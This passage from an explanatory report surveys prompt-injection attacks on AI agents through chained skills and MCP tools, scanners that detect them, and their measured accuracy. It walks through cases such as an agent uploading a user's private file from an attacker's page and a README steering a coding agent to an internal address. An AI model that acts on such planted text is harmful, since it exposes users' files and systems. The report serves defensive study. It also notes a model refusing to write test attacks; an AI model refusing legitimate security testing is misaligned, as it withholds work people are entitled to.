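The share may be low because a chain has to end in a skill that can do harm, such as one that runs code, sends data out or changes an agent's memory, and a strict scanner may flag such a skill on its own. The flag doesn't identify the other skill that would feed it hostile text. But a chain breaks if any of its skills is missing, so a company that refused every skill flagged by Cisco's scanner would have avoided 522 of the 612 chains without analysing any combinations. Li and colleagues don't report how many of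 the 13,598 skills the company would have had to give up.

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested such a policy in *CompoSkill*. They installed sets of ClawHub skills suited to particular jobs and counted how often an agent under attack passed sensitive material from the first skill in a chain to the last. Without a scanner, this happened in 63.2% of cases. When they removed every skill that a scanner flagged, the rate fell to between 31.6% and 40.8%, depending on which of three scanners they used. The strictest scanner also modestly lowered the agent's score on ordinary work, from 0.69 to 0.60. Blocking flagged skills prevented up to half of the chains, and the rest still formed from skills that the scanner had accepted.

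Longer chains were sometimes easier to complete. With the model DeepSeek-V4, attacks succeeded 35.2% of the time with two skills, 55.4% with three and 21.8% with six. Liu and colleagues suggest that a middle skill can make the last step look routine, for instance by turning stolen settings into an audit report, but that each further step is another point where the attack can fail.

### SCAN-MCP and the tools on one server

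Zha and colleagues' scanner, SCAN-MCP, looks for chains among the tools of a single MCP server. It finds the code behind each tool, and a language model lists the tool's sources and sinks. For each ordered pair of tools, the model then judges whether the first could produce something the second uses, such as a file or a database record, or set up a condition the second needs. A server with 22 tools has 462 such pairs.

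Fixed rules discard most possible chains. A chain must start with untrusted input and end with an operation that could harm the server or expose data to the network. It must include at least one data transfer and no more than four tools. The falling success rates in the *CompoSkill* test give some support for the four-tool limit. A model then drafts an attack for each remaining chain and predicts its effect, and the chain becomes a reported finding.

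Zha and colleagues ran SCAN-MCP on 10,121 servers with 90,200 tools, which they had collected between April and July 2025. They then sampled 100 servers and tried to reproduce every reported finding on them in a sandbox.

| Type of finding | Reported, all servers | Reported, sample | Confirmed, sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tool | 18,701 | 130 | 105 |
| Chain of tools | 8,422 | 20 | 19 |
| Total | 27,123 | 150 | 124 |

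For the 19 confirmed chains, the researchers also tried the last tool by itself, from the same starting point and with the same privileges. It never produced the predicted effect, so the harm depended on the combination. Some of the 26 unconfirmed reports may still be real, because confirming them required a login or a storage service that the analysts did not have.

Testing confirmed 124 of the 150 sampled reports as flaws, a precision of 83%. The other 26,973 reports remain untested. Applying the same rate to all 27,123 reports would be unreliable and would suggest more than 22,000 flaws. Several reports can describe one defect, and nobody has counted the distinct defects. The sample also differs from the full collection. It had one chain report for every five servers, while the full collection had about four for every five. Servers with 50 or more tools produced 30.9% of all chain reports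 but none of those in the sample. The 19 confirmed chains came from only nine servers.

SCAN-MCP misses flaws as well. When the researchers switched off the filters that reject poorly supported proposals, reports on the sample rose from 150 to 519 and confirmed flaws rose from 124 to 168. The filters had therefore rejected at least 44 real flaws, including eight chains.

A confirmed finding here means something different from a successful chain in the KnotScryer study, because the analysts called the tools themselves. They proved that the tools can do the damage, but not that hostile text could persuade an agent to use them that way. This difference matters a great deal on a server that only the company's own agent can reach, but hardly at all on a public server without a login, where an attacker can call the tools directly.

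One confirmed chain involved a widely used server that lets an agent control a web browser. The agent opens an attacker's page, clicks the page's button for choosing a file, and uploads a private file from the user's computer. Opening the page and clicking the button affect only the browser, and uploading files is a normal feature. The maker at first considered the report outside its security scope, but about two weeks later it fixed the problem by changing how the server handles file paths.

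### How common the ingredients are

SCAN-MCP doesn't examine chains that cross from one server to another, although users often install several servers from different makers. In *Parasites in the Toolchain*, Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025) looked for tools that could form such chains, meaning those with any of the three capabilities in Willison's trifecta. Of 12,230 tools on 1,360 public servers, they judged 5,666 potentially risky from their descriptions. They then ran the tools and confirmed at least one of the capabilities in 1,062 (8.7% of the total). Of these, 487 could bring in outside text, 406 could read private data and 190 could send data out, with a few doing more than one.

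The confirmed count of 1,062 is a minimum, and the rest of the 5,666 tools are not necessarily harmless. About 30% of the servers required access tokens that were hard to get, some because they called for a credit card or a company account, and others failed to run reliably.

Of the servers surveyed, 370 (27.2%) had at least one of these tools, but only two offered all three capabilities. Someone reviewing servers one at a time would therefore find almost none that could complete a theft alone. But based on the survey's counts, someone who installed ten of these servers at random would have all three capabilities about 21% of the time. People don't choose servers at random, and someone who wants an agent to handle mail, files and web pages is even more likely to have all three.

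Tools that together have the capabilities for an attack do not always produce one. Zhao and colleagues built ten chains, nine of them from randomly paired tools on different servers, and tried each ten times in the code editor Cursor with automatic approval on. Nine chains worked at least once, but only 36 of the 100 attempts succeeded. The chain that never worked combined a web scraper, a work planner and a tool for naming folders in a music collection, and the researchers concluded that a model is less likely to connect tools with unrelated purposes. KnotScryer's check for a single plausible task is based on the same idea.

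The choice of model mattered even more. The researchers tested several models in up to five agent programs, using one chain that read a web page, opened a local file and sent an email. GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet each resisted all 75 attempts, while DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash failed to resist most of theirs. The later GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed about three quarters of KnotScryer's chains, so a model's resistance to one planted message is poor evidence that it will resist others.

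A company can also check combinations before anyone installs them. Wang and colleagues propose a program that adds a new skill's capabilities to those already installed and compares the total with ten forbidden combinations, which takes less than a millisecond. But the program raises many false alarms. Among pairs of skills that had each passed the same test alone, it flagged 22% of the pairs, while the researchers estimate that about 4% of the pairs were real risks. In a typical set of 20 such skills, which form 190 pairs, it would flag about 42 pairs to catch about 8 real risks. As a less drastic remedy than refusing the installation, Li and colleagues suggest that the agent program could keep the two skills of a dangerous pair from being available at the same time. That works if no task needs both, but an agent that answers email has to read and send in the same session.

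## How do scanners examine a tool or skill, and how often are they right?

Every skill in the KnotScryer study had passed ClawHub's own scanners. Whether a pass is good evidence of safety depends on what the scanners examine and how often they are right. Most scanners use one or more of four techniques: matching text patterns, looking files up in malware databases, asking a language model for a judgement, and tracing how data moves through code.

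*Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes a malicious skill that the four techniques would treat very differently. The skill summarises spreadsheet files, and its last step tells the agent to upload the file to an outside address, supposedly for validation. The attack works through this written instruction alone and needs no code.

### Patterns, malware databases and language models

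A pattern scanner searches a skill's files for words or code that its rules list as suspicious. A rule against uploading files to web addresses would flag the spreadsheet skill, but also a legitimate backup skill. The open-source scanner skillscan-security also scores combinations of words, such as "ignore" and "instructions", which often occur together in prompt injections but could also appear in a harmless request to ignore blank rows and follow the instructions below.

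ramimac.me's *Claude Code Skills Scanner Benchmark* had AI agents review the five skills that each of eight scanners rated most dangerous, 35 different skills in all. The agents judged none of them malicious. All five of the skills from one scanner, Caterpillar, were security tools, which match many patterns because they contain lists of the phrases and commands the tools themselves look for. Another scanner searches for invisible characters, which can hide instructions from a human reader. Its top results included skills whose only invisible characters controlled the display of emoji. All eight scanners ran offline without a language model, although some offer one.

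Malware databases work best on files that somebody has seen before. VirusTotal passes a file to about 70 antivirus engines and reputation services, so if a skill includes a known password-stealing program, some of the engines will probably detect it. They would find nothing in the spreadsheet skill. Few skills contain much for the engines to examine. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) reports that only about 10% of the 67,453 skills in a 31 May snapshot of ClawHub included code files.

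A language model can consider whether a step serves the skill's stated purpose. For example, summarising a spreadsheet doesn't require uploading it, so a model has good reason to flag the upload. Products use the model's answer in different ways. Cisco's skill-scanner puts the skill's contents into one prompt and adds the model's findings to those from its rules, so the model can't remove anything the rules found. NVIDIA's SkillSpector has the model review every finding in a second pass and keeps only those the model confirms. Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard is an agent that reads the files, compares the skill's description with its code, and then reviews its own findings. A review step should reduce false alarms, but Yang and colleagues found that models sometimes recognised a real threat and then dismissed it as harmless or outside their task.

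The results also depend on what the scanner prompts the model to look for. *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask* (2026) studied instructions that loosen human oversight, such as telling an agent to go ahead without permission. It scored scanners by F1, which combines sensitivity (the share of bad items flagged) and precision (the share of flags that are right) into one number from 0 to 1. The highest score from any configuration of Cisco's and NVIDIA's scanners was 0.36. The model behind their language stage scored 0.65 when the researchers asked it about oversight instead of maliciousness. Depending on the configuration, 13% to 29% of the scanners' flags were for instructions that make an agent more careful.

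Models can be very good at finding risks that researchers have planted. In *From Fixed-Suite Benchmarking to Skill-Centered Assessment* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 searched 29 skills for 21 kinds of risk and found 97.0% of the high-severity risks. The study treats each finding only as evidence that a risk exists, and runs the skill separately to test whether an agent would act on it. A high detection rate is also easy to achieve if false alarms don't matter, since a scanner that flags everything finds every risk.

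### Tracing data in both directions

The remaining technique, tracing, would find nothing in the spreadsheet skill because there is no code to follow. It is more useful for MCP servers, which are programs. A tracer marks every value that an attacker could control, follows it through the code, and reports a path if it reaches a dangerous operation. Suppose a server has a tool for reading reports:

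```
path = arguments["path"]
full_name = "/reports/" + path
return read_file(full_name)
```

An attacker who influences the agent may control the path. The second line copies it into `full_name`, and the third uses that name to open a file. A path beginning with `../` would lead out of the reports folder, so the tracer should flag this tool. If the developer added a line that rejected such paths, the tracer should no longer flag it. A pattern scanner that flagged every use of `read_file` would flag both versions.

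A scanner for MCP servers needs to trace the data a server returns as well as the data it receives, because the returned data goes to a language model. *Unsafe by Flow* (Hou, Zhao and Wang, 2026) presents a tracer called MCP-BiFlow that does both. Its main example is a server with a tool called `fetch_html`, which takes a web address and returns the page. The address reaches the function that makes the network request, so an attacker might get the server to contact a private machine that outsiders can't reach. The tool then returns the page to the model, which may follow text written by a stranger as an instruction. A tracer that followed only incoming data would stop at the network request and never report the returned page.

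The two directions can also combine in one attack. In a server for managing Kubernetes (a system that runs packaged programs), text in a program's log could influence the agent's next tool call. An attacker who can write to the log therefore has a way to reach a tool that runs commands.

A tracer also has to find where each tool's code begins, which is harder on MCP servers than on ordinary websites. Hou and colleagues examined 200 projects and found that 54 of the 100 in Python declared their tools in the simplest way, but only 30 of the 100 in JavaScript or TypeScript did. Many of the others sent every request to a general handler, which then chose the tool by name. A tracer that doesn't support this arrangement can't find where the tool's code begins, so it can't start tracing.

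The researchers tested MCP-BiFlow on 32 publicly known flaws, and it found 30. Among general code analysers, CodeQL found 1, Semgrep 8 and Snyk Code 10. MCPScan, a scanner designed for MCP servers, found 11. The comparison somewhat favours MCP-BiFlow, since its makers assembled the test and included some kinds of flaw that MCPScan does not cover. The test contained no safe servers, so it could not measure false alarms. It also provides little evidence about the outward direction, since only eight of the flaws involved returned content, and in all eight that content went on to cause a harmful request.

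MCP-BiFlow flagged 549 groups of possible flaws in 15,452 real servers. Reviewers rejected 216 of these in a first pass, most often because the user's input did not control where a request went. They merged related groups during the review and confirmed 118 vulnerable paths in 87 servers. Because of the merging, 118 out of 549 is not a precision figure, but a developer given the original list would have had to discard a large part of it.

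### Alarms about MCP servers

Early scanners instead missed many malicious servers. For a September 2025 test in *When MCP Servers Attack*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues generated 120 malicious servers, ten for each of twelve kinds of attack. Invariant Labs' mcp-scan caught four. It mainly examined tool descriptions, and most of the attacks were elsewhere in the server. Like agent-scan, it had to start a server to inspect it, which risked running malicious code. AI-Infra-Guard, using GPT-4o, caught more, but its results varied by kind of attack. It caught all ten servers with malicious start-up code but none of the ten with deceptive information about the server itself, such as a name imitating that of PayPal's official server. Each scan cost about $0.50 and took around ten minutes.

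A scanner that reads only descriptions still has the same blind spot, though models and scanners have changed a great deal since then. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) ran Cisco's mcp-scanner in its offline pattern mode on the tool lists from 1,907 agent sessions, some of which used tampered servers. The scanner flagged 15.9% of the bad cases and 16.3% of the good ones, so it did no better than chance. It missed reworded injections and could not detect changes to a server's code.

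By 2026, the larger problem was false alarms. For *Rethinking MCP Security*, Chen, An and colleagues (2026) assembled MCPZoo, a collection of 64,611 different MCP servers, and prepared more than 37,000 of them for live testing. Existing scanners flagged 96.89% of the servers as risky. Fewer than half of the alerts in a sample the researchers checked by hand were correct, and the scanners' results were inconsistent with one another.

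The check on alerts doesn't prove that half of the servers are safe, because one server can have many alerts. If a server had five independent alerts, each with a 50% chance of being right, the chance that at least one was right would be 97%. A developer would still have to check all five, and a label that applies to nearly every server doesn't help anyone choose between servers.

Zha and colleagues compared SCAN-MCP with other scanners on their 100 sampled servers, using the same sandbox test for all.

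| Scanner | Method | Reports | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semgrep | Rules for dangerous code | 141 | 27 (19%) |
| AI-Infra-Guard | Language-model agent | 191 | 70 (37%) |
| SCAN-MCP's main model, used alone | Language model reading the whole project | 126 | 64 (51%) |
| SCAN-MCP | Language model with code extracts and fixed checks | 150 | 124 (83%) |

In this evaluation, Cisco's mcp-scanner checked whether each tool's code matched its description. It produced only two reports, both wrong. The other scanners' errors came from how they work. Semgrep flagged dangerous functions that attackers couldn't reach or that the surrounding code already restricted. AI-Infra-Guard treated ordinary error messages as information leaks.

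SCAN-MCP was the most precise scanner, but it missed flaws that the others found. Among flaws in single tools, AI-Infra-Guard had 43 confirmed findings that SCAN-MCP missed, and the model used alone had 44. A company that ran only SCAN-MCP on these 100 servers would waste less time on false alarms but would miss dozens of real flaws.

### The ClawHub audit

ClawHub displays results from several scanners for each skill. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) compared three of them across the marketplace: one based on a language model, one that applies static rules to text and code, and VirusTotal. In June, 61,990 skills had usable results from all three. At least one scanner flagged 24,148 of these skills, but all three flagged only 446.

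When scanners disagree about a skill, some of them must be wrong by any single standard, but the disagreement doesn't show which ones. To find out, Xiong and Zhang needed skills that people had judged independently. To ensure that people and scanners had examined the same files, they kept only skills whose latest version exactly matched a copy archived on 20 March. That left a pool of 276 skills, 122 with at least one flag and 154 with none.

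Xiong and Zhang drew 180 skills from this pool, 80 flagged and 100 unflagged, with at least one for every combination of flags. Two reviewers, with seven and five years of experience, judged each skill without seeing the scanners' results, then discussed their disagreements. In the end they flagged 69 skills and left 111 unflagged. Because the sample overrepresented some groups, Xiong and Zhang weighted each skill by the number of skills in the pool it represented.

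The reviewers flagged a skill if it raised a definite concern that needed human review, such as a risk to privacy or money. A flag did not mean that the skill was malicious. The reviewers did not flag a skill just for being able to do something sensitive if it came with an explanation of its purpose and adequate safeguards. The scanners' flags were mostly mild too. The language-model scanner labelled 22,862 skills suspicious and one malicious.

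The table compares the scanners with the reviewers. Specificity is the share of good items that a scanner leaves unflagged, and the ranges are 95% intervals.

| Scanner | Sensitivity | Specificity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 61.06% (53–70) | 81.28% (76–87) | 67.40% (56–78) |
| Static rules | 21.67% (17–27) | 95.38% (92–99) | 74.84% (57–92) |
| VirusTotal | 25.11% (19–31) | 84.54% (81–88) | 50.74% (39–63) |

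The most sensitive scanner missed nearly two in five skills that needed review. Of the skills that no scanner flagged, a weighted 24.16% needed review.

The published rates suggest that reviewing every skill flagged by any of the three scanners would have caught only slightly more of the skills that needed review than using the language-model scanner alone. They imply that about 107 of the 276 skills needed review, and that the language-model scanner caught about 65 of them with 97 flags. Adding the other two scanners would have raised the number of flags to 122, but only four or five of the 25 extra skills would have needed review, so precision would have fallen from 67% to about 57%.

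These results are for a small and unusual group of skills. The pool excludes every skill created or updated after 20 March, but most of the skills visible in June were created in March and April, so the rates could differ for newer skills. The reviewers' standard is also broader than VirusTotal's, since an antivirus engine is not designed to detect careless handling of private data.

### Do the scanners look for different things?

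Koc and colleagues, who build and run scanners at the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, also argue that scanners flag different skills because each looks for different problems. They compared VirusTotal, static rules and SkillSpector on the May snapshot. Of the 35,600 skills that at least one scanner flagged, 81.9% were flagged by only one, and all three flagged just 0.69% of the full collection. VirusTotal looks for known malware in bundled files, static rules look for dangerous code and exposed passwords, and SkillSpector looks for instructions that give an agent too much power.

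ClawHub's final verdicts fit this account. Another language model produces each verdict from the scanners' results and information about the skill's origin. VirusTotal had flagged 72.8% of the 206 skills the model labeled malicious, and SkillSpector had flagged 6.8%. Of the 25,504 skills labeled suspicious, VirusTotal had flagged 12.7% and SkillSpector 75.3%. But the verdicts are weak evidence that either scanner was right, because the model used their results. Koc and colleagues acknowledge this problem and plan a later version with human labels.

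The small overlap also exaggerates the disagreement. SkillSpector flagged 32,856 skills and VirusTotal 5,225, so even if SkillSpector had flagged every skill that VirusTotal did, the two would have agreed on only 16% of the skills that either one flagged. The actual figure was 9.4%. It is more informative to look at how much of the smaller set SkillSpector also flagged. It flagged 63% of the skills that VirusTotal flagged and 79% of those that the static rules flagged, compared with 49% of all skills. The scanners tend to flag the same skills, but the tendency is too weak for one scanner's result to confirm another's.

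Koc and colleagues also say that SkillSpector's findings are advice about risk, not accusations. In one example, a skill copies a user's meeting notes to local files, using the login from the user's desktop program. It gets SkillSpector's highest risk score, 100, but a final verdict of clean. They consider both results correct, because the skill openly does something sensitive that its user wants.

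This defence is less convincing because SkillSpector's reports include a recommendation as well as a description of the risk. When Yang and colleagues collected its reports on 84,560 ClawHub skills, 45.8% advised against installation. A user who reads "do not install" beside a useful skill has no reason to take it as only a description of what the skill can do.

### Tests on skills known to be malicious

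If scanners look for different things, it is fairer to test them on skills that everyone agrees are malicious. In *Malicious SkillBench*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) combined 13 public collections and removed duplicates and skills with conflicting labels, which left 7,505 malicious skills and 2,235 good ones. They ran three scanners and trained simple classifiers that judge a skill by its words. The classifiers did well on skills from the collections they were trained on. On skills from other collections, they caught about 95% of the malicious ones but wrongly flagged more than 60% of the good ones, because they had learned what the good skills in their training data looked like and treated unfamiliar ones as malicious.

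The scanners mostly made the opposite error. The table shows their results alongside those of two later studies, one by Yang and colleagues and the other *The Devil Wears Markdown* by Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026). Qwen3:8B and Qwen3.6 are language models that a company can run on its own computers.

| Study | Scanner and how it ran | Malicious skills caught | Good skills wrongly flagged |
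|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | SkillSpector, language model off | 0% | 0.6% |
| | Cisco skill-scanner, local mode | 2.5% | 1.1% |
| | SkillFortify, offline | 25.3% | 49.9% |
| | Best word classifier | 95.6% | 62.4% |
| Truong-Le and colleagues | Cisco skill-scanner, default, language model off | 91% | 55% |
| | Cisco skill-scanner with Qwen3:8B | 85% | 67% |
| Yang and colleagues | Cisco skill-scanner with Qwen3.6 | 95.1% | 17.8% |
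| | skill-vetter with Qwen3.6 | 93.0% | 6.3% |

SkillFortify was twice as likely to flag a good skill as a malicious one, so on this test it did worse than flagging skills at random. That result depends heavily on one collection, which supplied 455 of the 545 good skills. The researchers tested SkillSpector without the language model that does much of its scanning, so its score of zero does not apply to the product as ClawHub uses it.

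Cisco's scanner appears in all three studies and caught from 2.5% to 95.1% of the malicious skills. Wang and colleagues gave it only each skill's main instruction text, without any scripts, and counted only findings of high or critical severity. Truong-Le and colleagues gave it whole skills and used a separate set of examples to choose how many alerts should count as a detection. Yang and colleagues added a language model. The studies also tested different skills. A vendor's advertised percentage therefore means little without the scanner's settings, the files it received and the rule for counting a flag.

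Turning on a language model does not always make a scanner more accurate. In a test by Truong-Le and colleagues, Cisco's scanner raised more false alarms and made fewer detections when it used the small model Qwen3:8B. Yang and colleagues found that AI-Infra-Guard's F1 on one collection of real malicious skills was 0.16 with DeepSeek-V4 and 0.79 with Qwen3.6. They also rewrote skill-vetter's prompt after studying its mistakes, which raised its average F1 in eight of nine settings, by up to 22.7 percentage points.

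Tests by people promoting their own scanner can give very different impressions of how accurate scanners are. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026), from the team behind AI-Infra-Guard, reports that with the strongest models, the team's scanner achieved what they call a "loose" F1 above 0.98 on SkillTrustBench, a benchmark they created. *SkillSentry* (2026), which presents a rival scanner, reports that existing scanners based on language models or agents wrongly flagged 42.85% to 53.68% of the good skills on the same benchmark. Both results could be accurate for the models and settings used, but neither reliably predicts how a scanner will perform elsewhere.

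Even the labels in these benchmarks are uncertain. Yang and colleagues re-examined 157 real skills that an earlier study had confirmed as malicious, and judged only 95 of them malicious. The rest seemed harmless, risky but without signs of bad intent, or too unclear to judge. The researchers left the risky and unclear skills out of their own test because the scanners do not distinguish these categories. This makes the test cleaner, but also easier than scanning a real marketplace, where a scanner has to handle every skill submitted.

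### Why most flags can be wrong

Benchmark results are also misleading because benchmarks contain a far higher share of malicious skills than a marketplace does. More than three quarters of the skills in MaliciousSkillBench are malicious, while ClawHub's automated review classified only 0.3% of the skills in the May snapshot as malicious.

Suppose a marketplace has 10,000 skills, of which 100 are bad, and uses a scanner with the sensitivity and specificity of the language-model scanner in the ClawHub audit:

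- Bad skills flagged: 100 × 0.6106 ≈ 61
- Good skills flagged: 9,900 × (1 − 0.8128) ≈ 1,853
- Share of flags that are right: 61 ÷ (61 + 1,853) ≈ 3%

The same scanner had a precision of 67% in the audit, where about 39% of the pool needed review. It is still as good at telling good skills from bad, but there are now 99 good skills for every bad one, so the good skills it wrongly flags far outnumber the bad ones it catches.

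| Bad skills among 10,000 | Bad skills flagged | Good skills flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,880 (as in the audit) | 2,369 | 1,146 | 67% |
| 1,000 | 611 | 1,685 | 27% |
| 100 | 61 | 1,853 | 3% |
| 10 | 6 | 1,870 | 0.3% |

This calculation is illustrative and does not estimate how many ClawHub flags are wrong. The audit measured how well the scanner finds skills that need review, and the scanner might be better or worse at finding malicious ones. The true number of malicious skills is also unknown.

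Even a better scanner would raise mostly false alarms. At the rates Yang and colleagues measured for skill-vetter, the same marketplace would get 93 correct flags and about 624 false alarms, so 13% of the flags would be right. With a sensitivity of 61%, a scanner would need a specificity of 99.4% for half of its flags to be right. Xiong and Zhang note that administrators of ordinary software repositories want almost no false alarms from malware detectors, and that the detectors researchers have evaluated did not meet that standard.

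### Sorting skills for human review

A scanner whose flags are 97% wrong would be a very poor way to block skills automatically, but it could still help people decide which skills to read first. In the example, reviewers who read only the 1,914 flagged skills would find 61 of the 100 bad ones, about three times the 19 or so they would find by reading the same number chosen at random. They would miss the other 39, which are among the 8,086 skills the scanner did not flag.

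Koc and colleagues defend the scanners on these grounds. They recommend several layers of checks, with people judging the disputed cases, and oppose using any one scanner to allow or block a skill. That design is reasonable, but it needs enough reviewers. Spending ten minutes on each of the 24,148 skills that at least one scanner flagged in June would take about 4,000 hours, or two years for one full-time employee. Xiong and Zhang found little sign of such effort on ClawHub's public pages. None of the 65,175 listings was marked as awaiting review, and 78% had no stars or comments.

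## Does trying the attack settle whether a finding is real?

A scanner's flag shows a reviewer where to look, and the reviewer can then try to exploit the flaw to find out whether it matters. For example, the invoice agent's attachment tool never checks file names. Reading its code can show that a crafted name would place a file outside the attachments folder, but not whether such a name ever reaches the tool. The model might name every attachment after its supplier before saving it, or a filter might reject the email. Running the attack tests whether the agent reaches the flawed step and whether a safeguard stops the attack first.

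### From a graph to a staged attack

*AgentLens* describes a program that builds such tests from an agent's source code. It draws a graph of the agent's components, such as its model interfaces, tools and memory, and the calls and data that pass between them. It then attaches possible weaknesses to the components. Some come from public reports of flaws in other agents, and Claude Code finds the rest by searching the source code with ten purpose-built skills. The program also records the agent's safeguards, such as input checks, permission rules and human approval.

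Next, it follows the lines from every place where an attacker could supply text, such as an uploaded file, to every sensitive operation, such as a system command. It drops any path that lies wholly inside another. When several paths share a start, an end and the same weaknesses, it keeps only one. The researchers tested all the remaining paths, but a tester who is short of time can rank them by a score that is higher for severe weaknesses and lower for longer paths.

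A language model then writes an attack for each path, taking into account the safeguards the attack has to get past. Many sensitive operations happen only in the middle of a task, so the model also writes a conversation of up to five turns in which the attack is one part of ordinary-looking work. The program runs the conversation on a test copy of the agent with its usual safeguards on. It checks the result against conditions the researchers set in advance for each type of flaw, and security experts review the evidence.

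One path in Aider, a coding assistant, ran from a project's README file to Aider's web page reader. The README gave an internal address on the cloud provider's network as the location of some documentation. Aider asks the user to confirm before it fetches a page, but neither the confirmation step nor the page reader checks whether the address is internal. This type of flaw is called server-side request forgery. In the staged conversation, the user asked Aider to write code that used the documentation and to test the connection, and Aider contacted the internal address.

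A code reviewer might have noticed either missing check. The test showed that both were missing on a route that an ordinary task could take. But the tester played the user as well as the attacker, so the test doesn't show how many real users would make that request and confirm it.

### Forty-four flaws in five agents

The researchers tested five popular coding agents, which took an average of 40 minutes each.

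| Agent | Components with possible weaknesses | Paths tested | Flaws confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aider | 60 | 19 | 8 |
| MetaGPT | 83 | 12 | 6 |
| Goose | 303 | 12 | 12 |
| Cline | 58 | 16 | 8 |
| Roo-Code | 31 | 11 | 10 |
| Total | 535 | 70 | 44 |

The number of weak components did not reliably predict the number of paths. Goose had more than half of the weak components but fewer paths than Aider or Cline. The 44 confirmed flaws are 62.86% of the 70 paths. The remaining paths are not necessarily false alarms, since a better attack might have worked on some of them.

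Twelve of the 44 flaws have CVE numbers so far. Six are code injections; for example, hostile text in a project's documentation or a tool's response changes what the agent does. Two are path traversals. The other four are the request forgery in Aider, a way to skip the checks a project runs before accepting new code, unsafe database queries, and a login code sent unencrypted.

The severity of a confirmed flaw still depends on who can trigger it. One of the path traversals, in MetaGPT, lets a user read files outside the agent's workspace by supplying the files' location. Someone running MetaGPT on her own laptop gains nothing from this because she can already open those files. On a shared server, the flaw could expose other people's files.

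The researchers also compared AgentLens with two earlier tools, AgentFuzz and Agent Audit. On Langflow, a program for building agents, AgentLens found 11 confirmed flaws, AgentFuzz found 3 and Agent Audit found none. Agent Audit only reads code, and its false alarms included dummy passwords in test files. AgentFuzz runs attacks, but looks for flaws that a single message can trigger. On Aider, it identified 171 routes through the code to 44 dangerous operations, discarded the irrelevant ones and wrote 30 test messages. None of the messages reached a dangerous operation. AgentLens confirmed eight flaws in the same program, and Agent Audit found three without running anything.

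AgentLens misses flaws too. It found 15 of 20 publicly known flaws in OpenClaw, with no false alarms. Claude Opus 4.6, the model that AgentLens uses, found at most two on its own. When the researchers repeated the attack stage on Aider five times with the same graph, four runs confirmed seven flaws and one confirmed eight, so each of the four missed at least one flaw that the other run had shown to be real.

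### Attacking MCP servers through an agent

*VIPER-MCP* (Sun, Kang and colleagues, 2026) starts from a code tracer instead of a graph of the whole agent. The program follows each MCP tool's inputs to three kinds of dangerous operation: running a command, contacting a web address and opening a file. It then identifies the tool each suspicious route belongs to, because the attack must get an agent to choose that tool.

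A language model writes four versions of a request, and the program gives each to an agent connected to the server. Code inside the server records every call to the dangerous functions, so the test doesn't rely on the agent's account of what it did. After each round, another model scores how close the agent came to using the right tool and how far the attacker's input got. If the agent chose the wrong tool, the program usually rewords the request. If the tool was right but the input didn't arrive intact, the program changes the input.

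These repeated rounds matter because agents often clean up the input they pass on, so a single attempt can miss a real vulnerability. One server expected a project number inside a web address and used it in a file name without checking it. When the program supplied something else, the agent replaced it with a number. The attack reached the file system in the fourth round and had a visible effect in the fifth. On another server, the agent kept neutralising the special characters that a command injection needs, and the attack took eight rounds.

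Sun and colleagues ran the program on 39,884 repositories and found 106 previously unknown flaws, 67 of which have CVE numbers. They counted a flaw only if an agent used the intended tool, the attacker's input reached the dangerous function and the attack had an observable effect. The full process took an average of 926 seconds per server, with 83 seconds spent tracing the code and nearly all the rest spent on attacks. At that rate, testing every repository one after another would take about 428 days.

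VIPER-MCP's 106 flaws aren't directly comparable with SCAN-MCP's 124 confirmed findings on only 100 servers, because the SCAN-MCP analysts called the tools themselves and covered more kinds of flaw, while VIPER-MCP had to work through an agent. VIPER-MCP also excluded tools that exist to run commands, and some servers needed outside services that were unavailable during the tests. The 106 flaws are therefore a minimum, and the other repositories aren't necessarily safe.

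In a separate test, VIPER-MCP found flaws in 120 of 130 servers known to be vulnerable and flagged none of 130 that two experts had judged safe. Cisco's scanner found 35 of the vulnerable servers and wrongly flagged 32 of the safe ones. The comparison favours VIPER-MCP, because VIPER-MCP had originally discovered the flaws in 67 of the vulnerable servers. The ten servers it missed had types of flaw that it doesn't look for, so they must be among the other 63, which means it missed 16% of those.

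The result also depended on which model wrote and judged the attacks. With GPT-5.4-mini in that role, the program triggered flaws in 83 to 88 of the 130 servers, depending on the model that ran the agent. With Claude Haiku 4.5, it triggered flaws in no more than two of the same servers, because Haiku refused to write attacks.

### What a failed attack leaves open

One successful attack proves that the flaw exists in the configuration tested, with that model and those safeguards. A failed attack is much weaker evidence that the flaw is absent, because different wording might have worked, or the same attack might succeed on another try.

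Repeating the test helps, but less than one might expect. Suppose a tester attacks the invoice agent 60 times, each attempt has the same chance of success, and none succeeds. If the true success rate were 5%, the chance of 60 failures in a row would be 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%. By the usual standard of 95% confidence, the tester can just rule out a rate of 5%, but a slightly lower rate is still plausible. At a rate of about 5%, an attacker with 100 tries has a 99.4% chance of at least one success:

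1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.994

If an attack fails in every trial, its highest plausible success rate is roughly three divided by the number of trials, which is called the rule of three.

| Trials without a success | Highest plausible rate | Attacker's chance with 10 tries | Attacker's chance with 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5% | 40% | 99.4% |
| 300 | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3% | 26% |
| 6,000 | 0.05% | 0.5% | 5% |

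To be reasonably sure that an attacker with 100 tries has no more than a 5% chance of succeeding, the tester would need about 6,000 failures in a row. These are worst cases, since the true rate could be anywhere from zero to the figure in the second column.

### Why attempts are not independent

The table assumes that attempts are independent, but real ones aren't. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures from a benchmark by Gray Swan, a security firm that stages attacks on AI models. A single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time. If attempts were independent, the success rate would rise to 38% with ten attempts and 99% with 100, but the measured rates were 33.6% and 63%.

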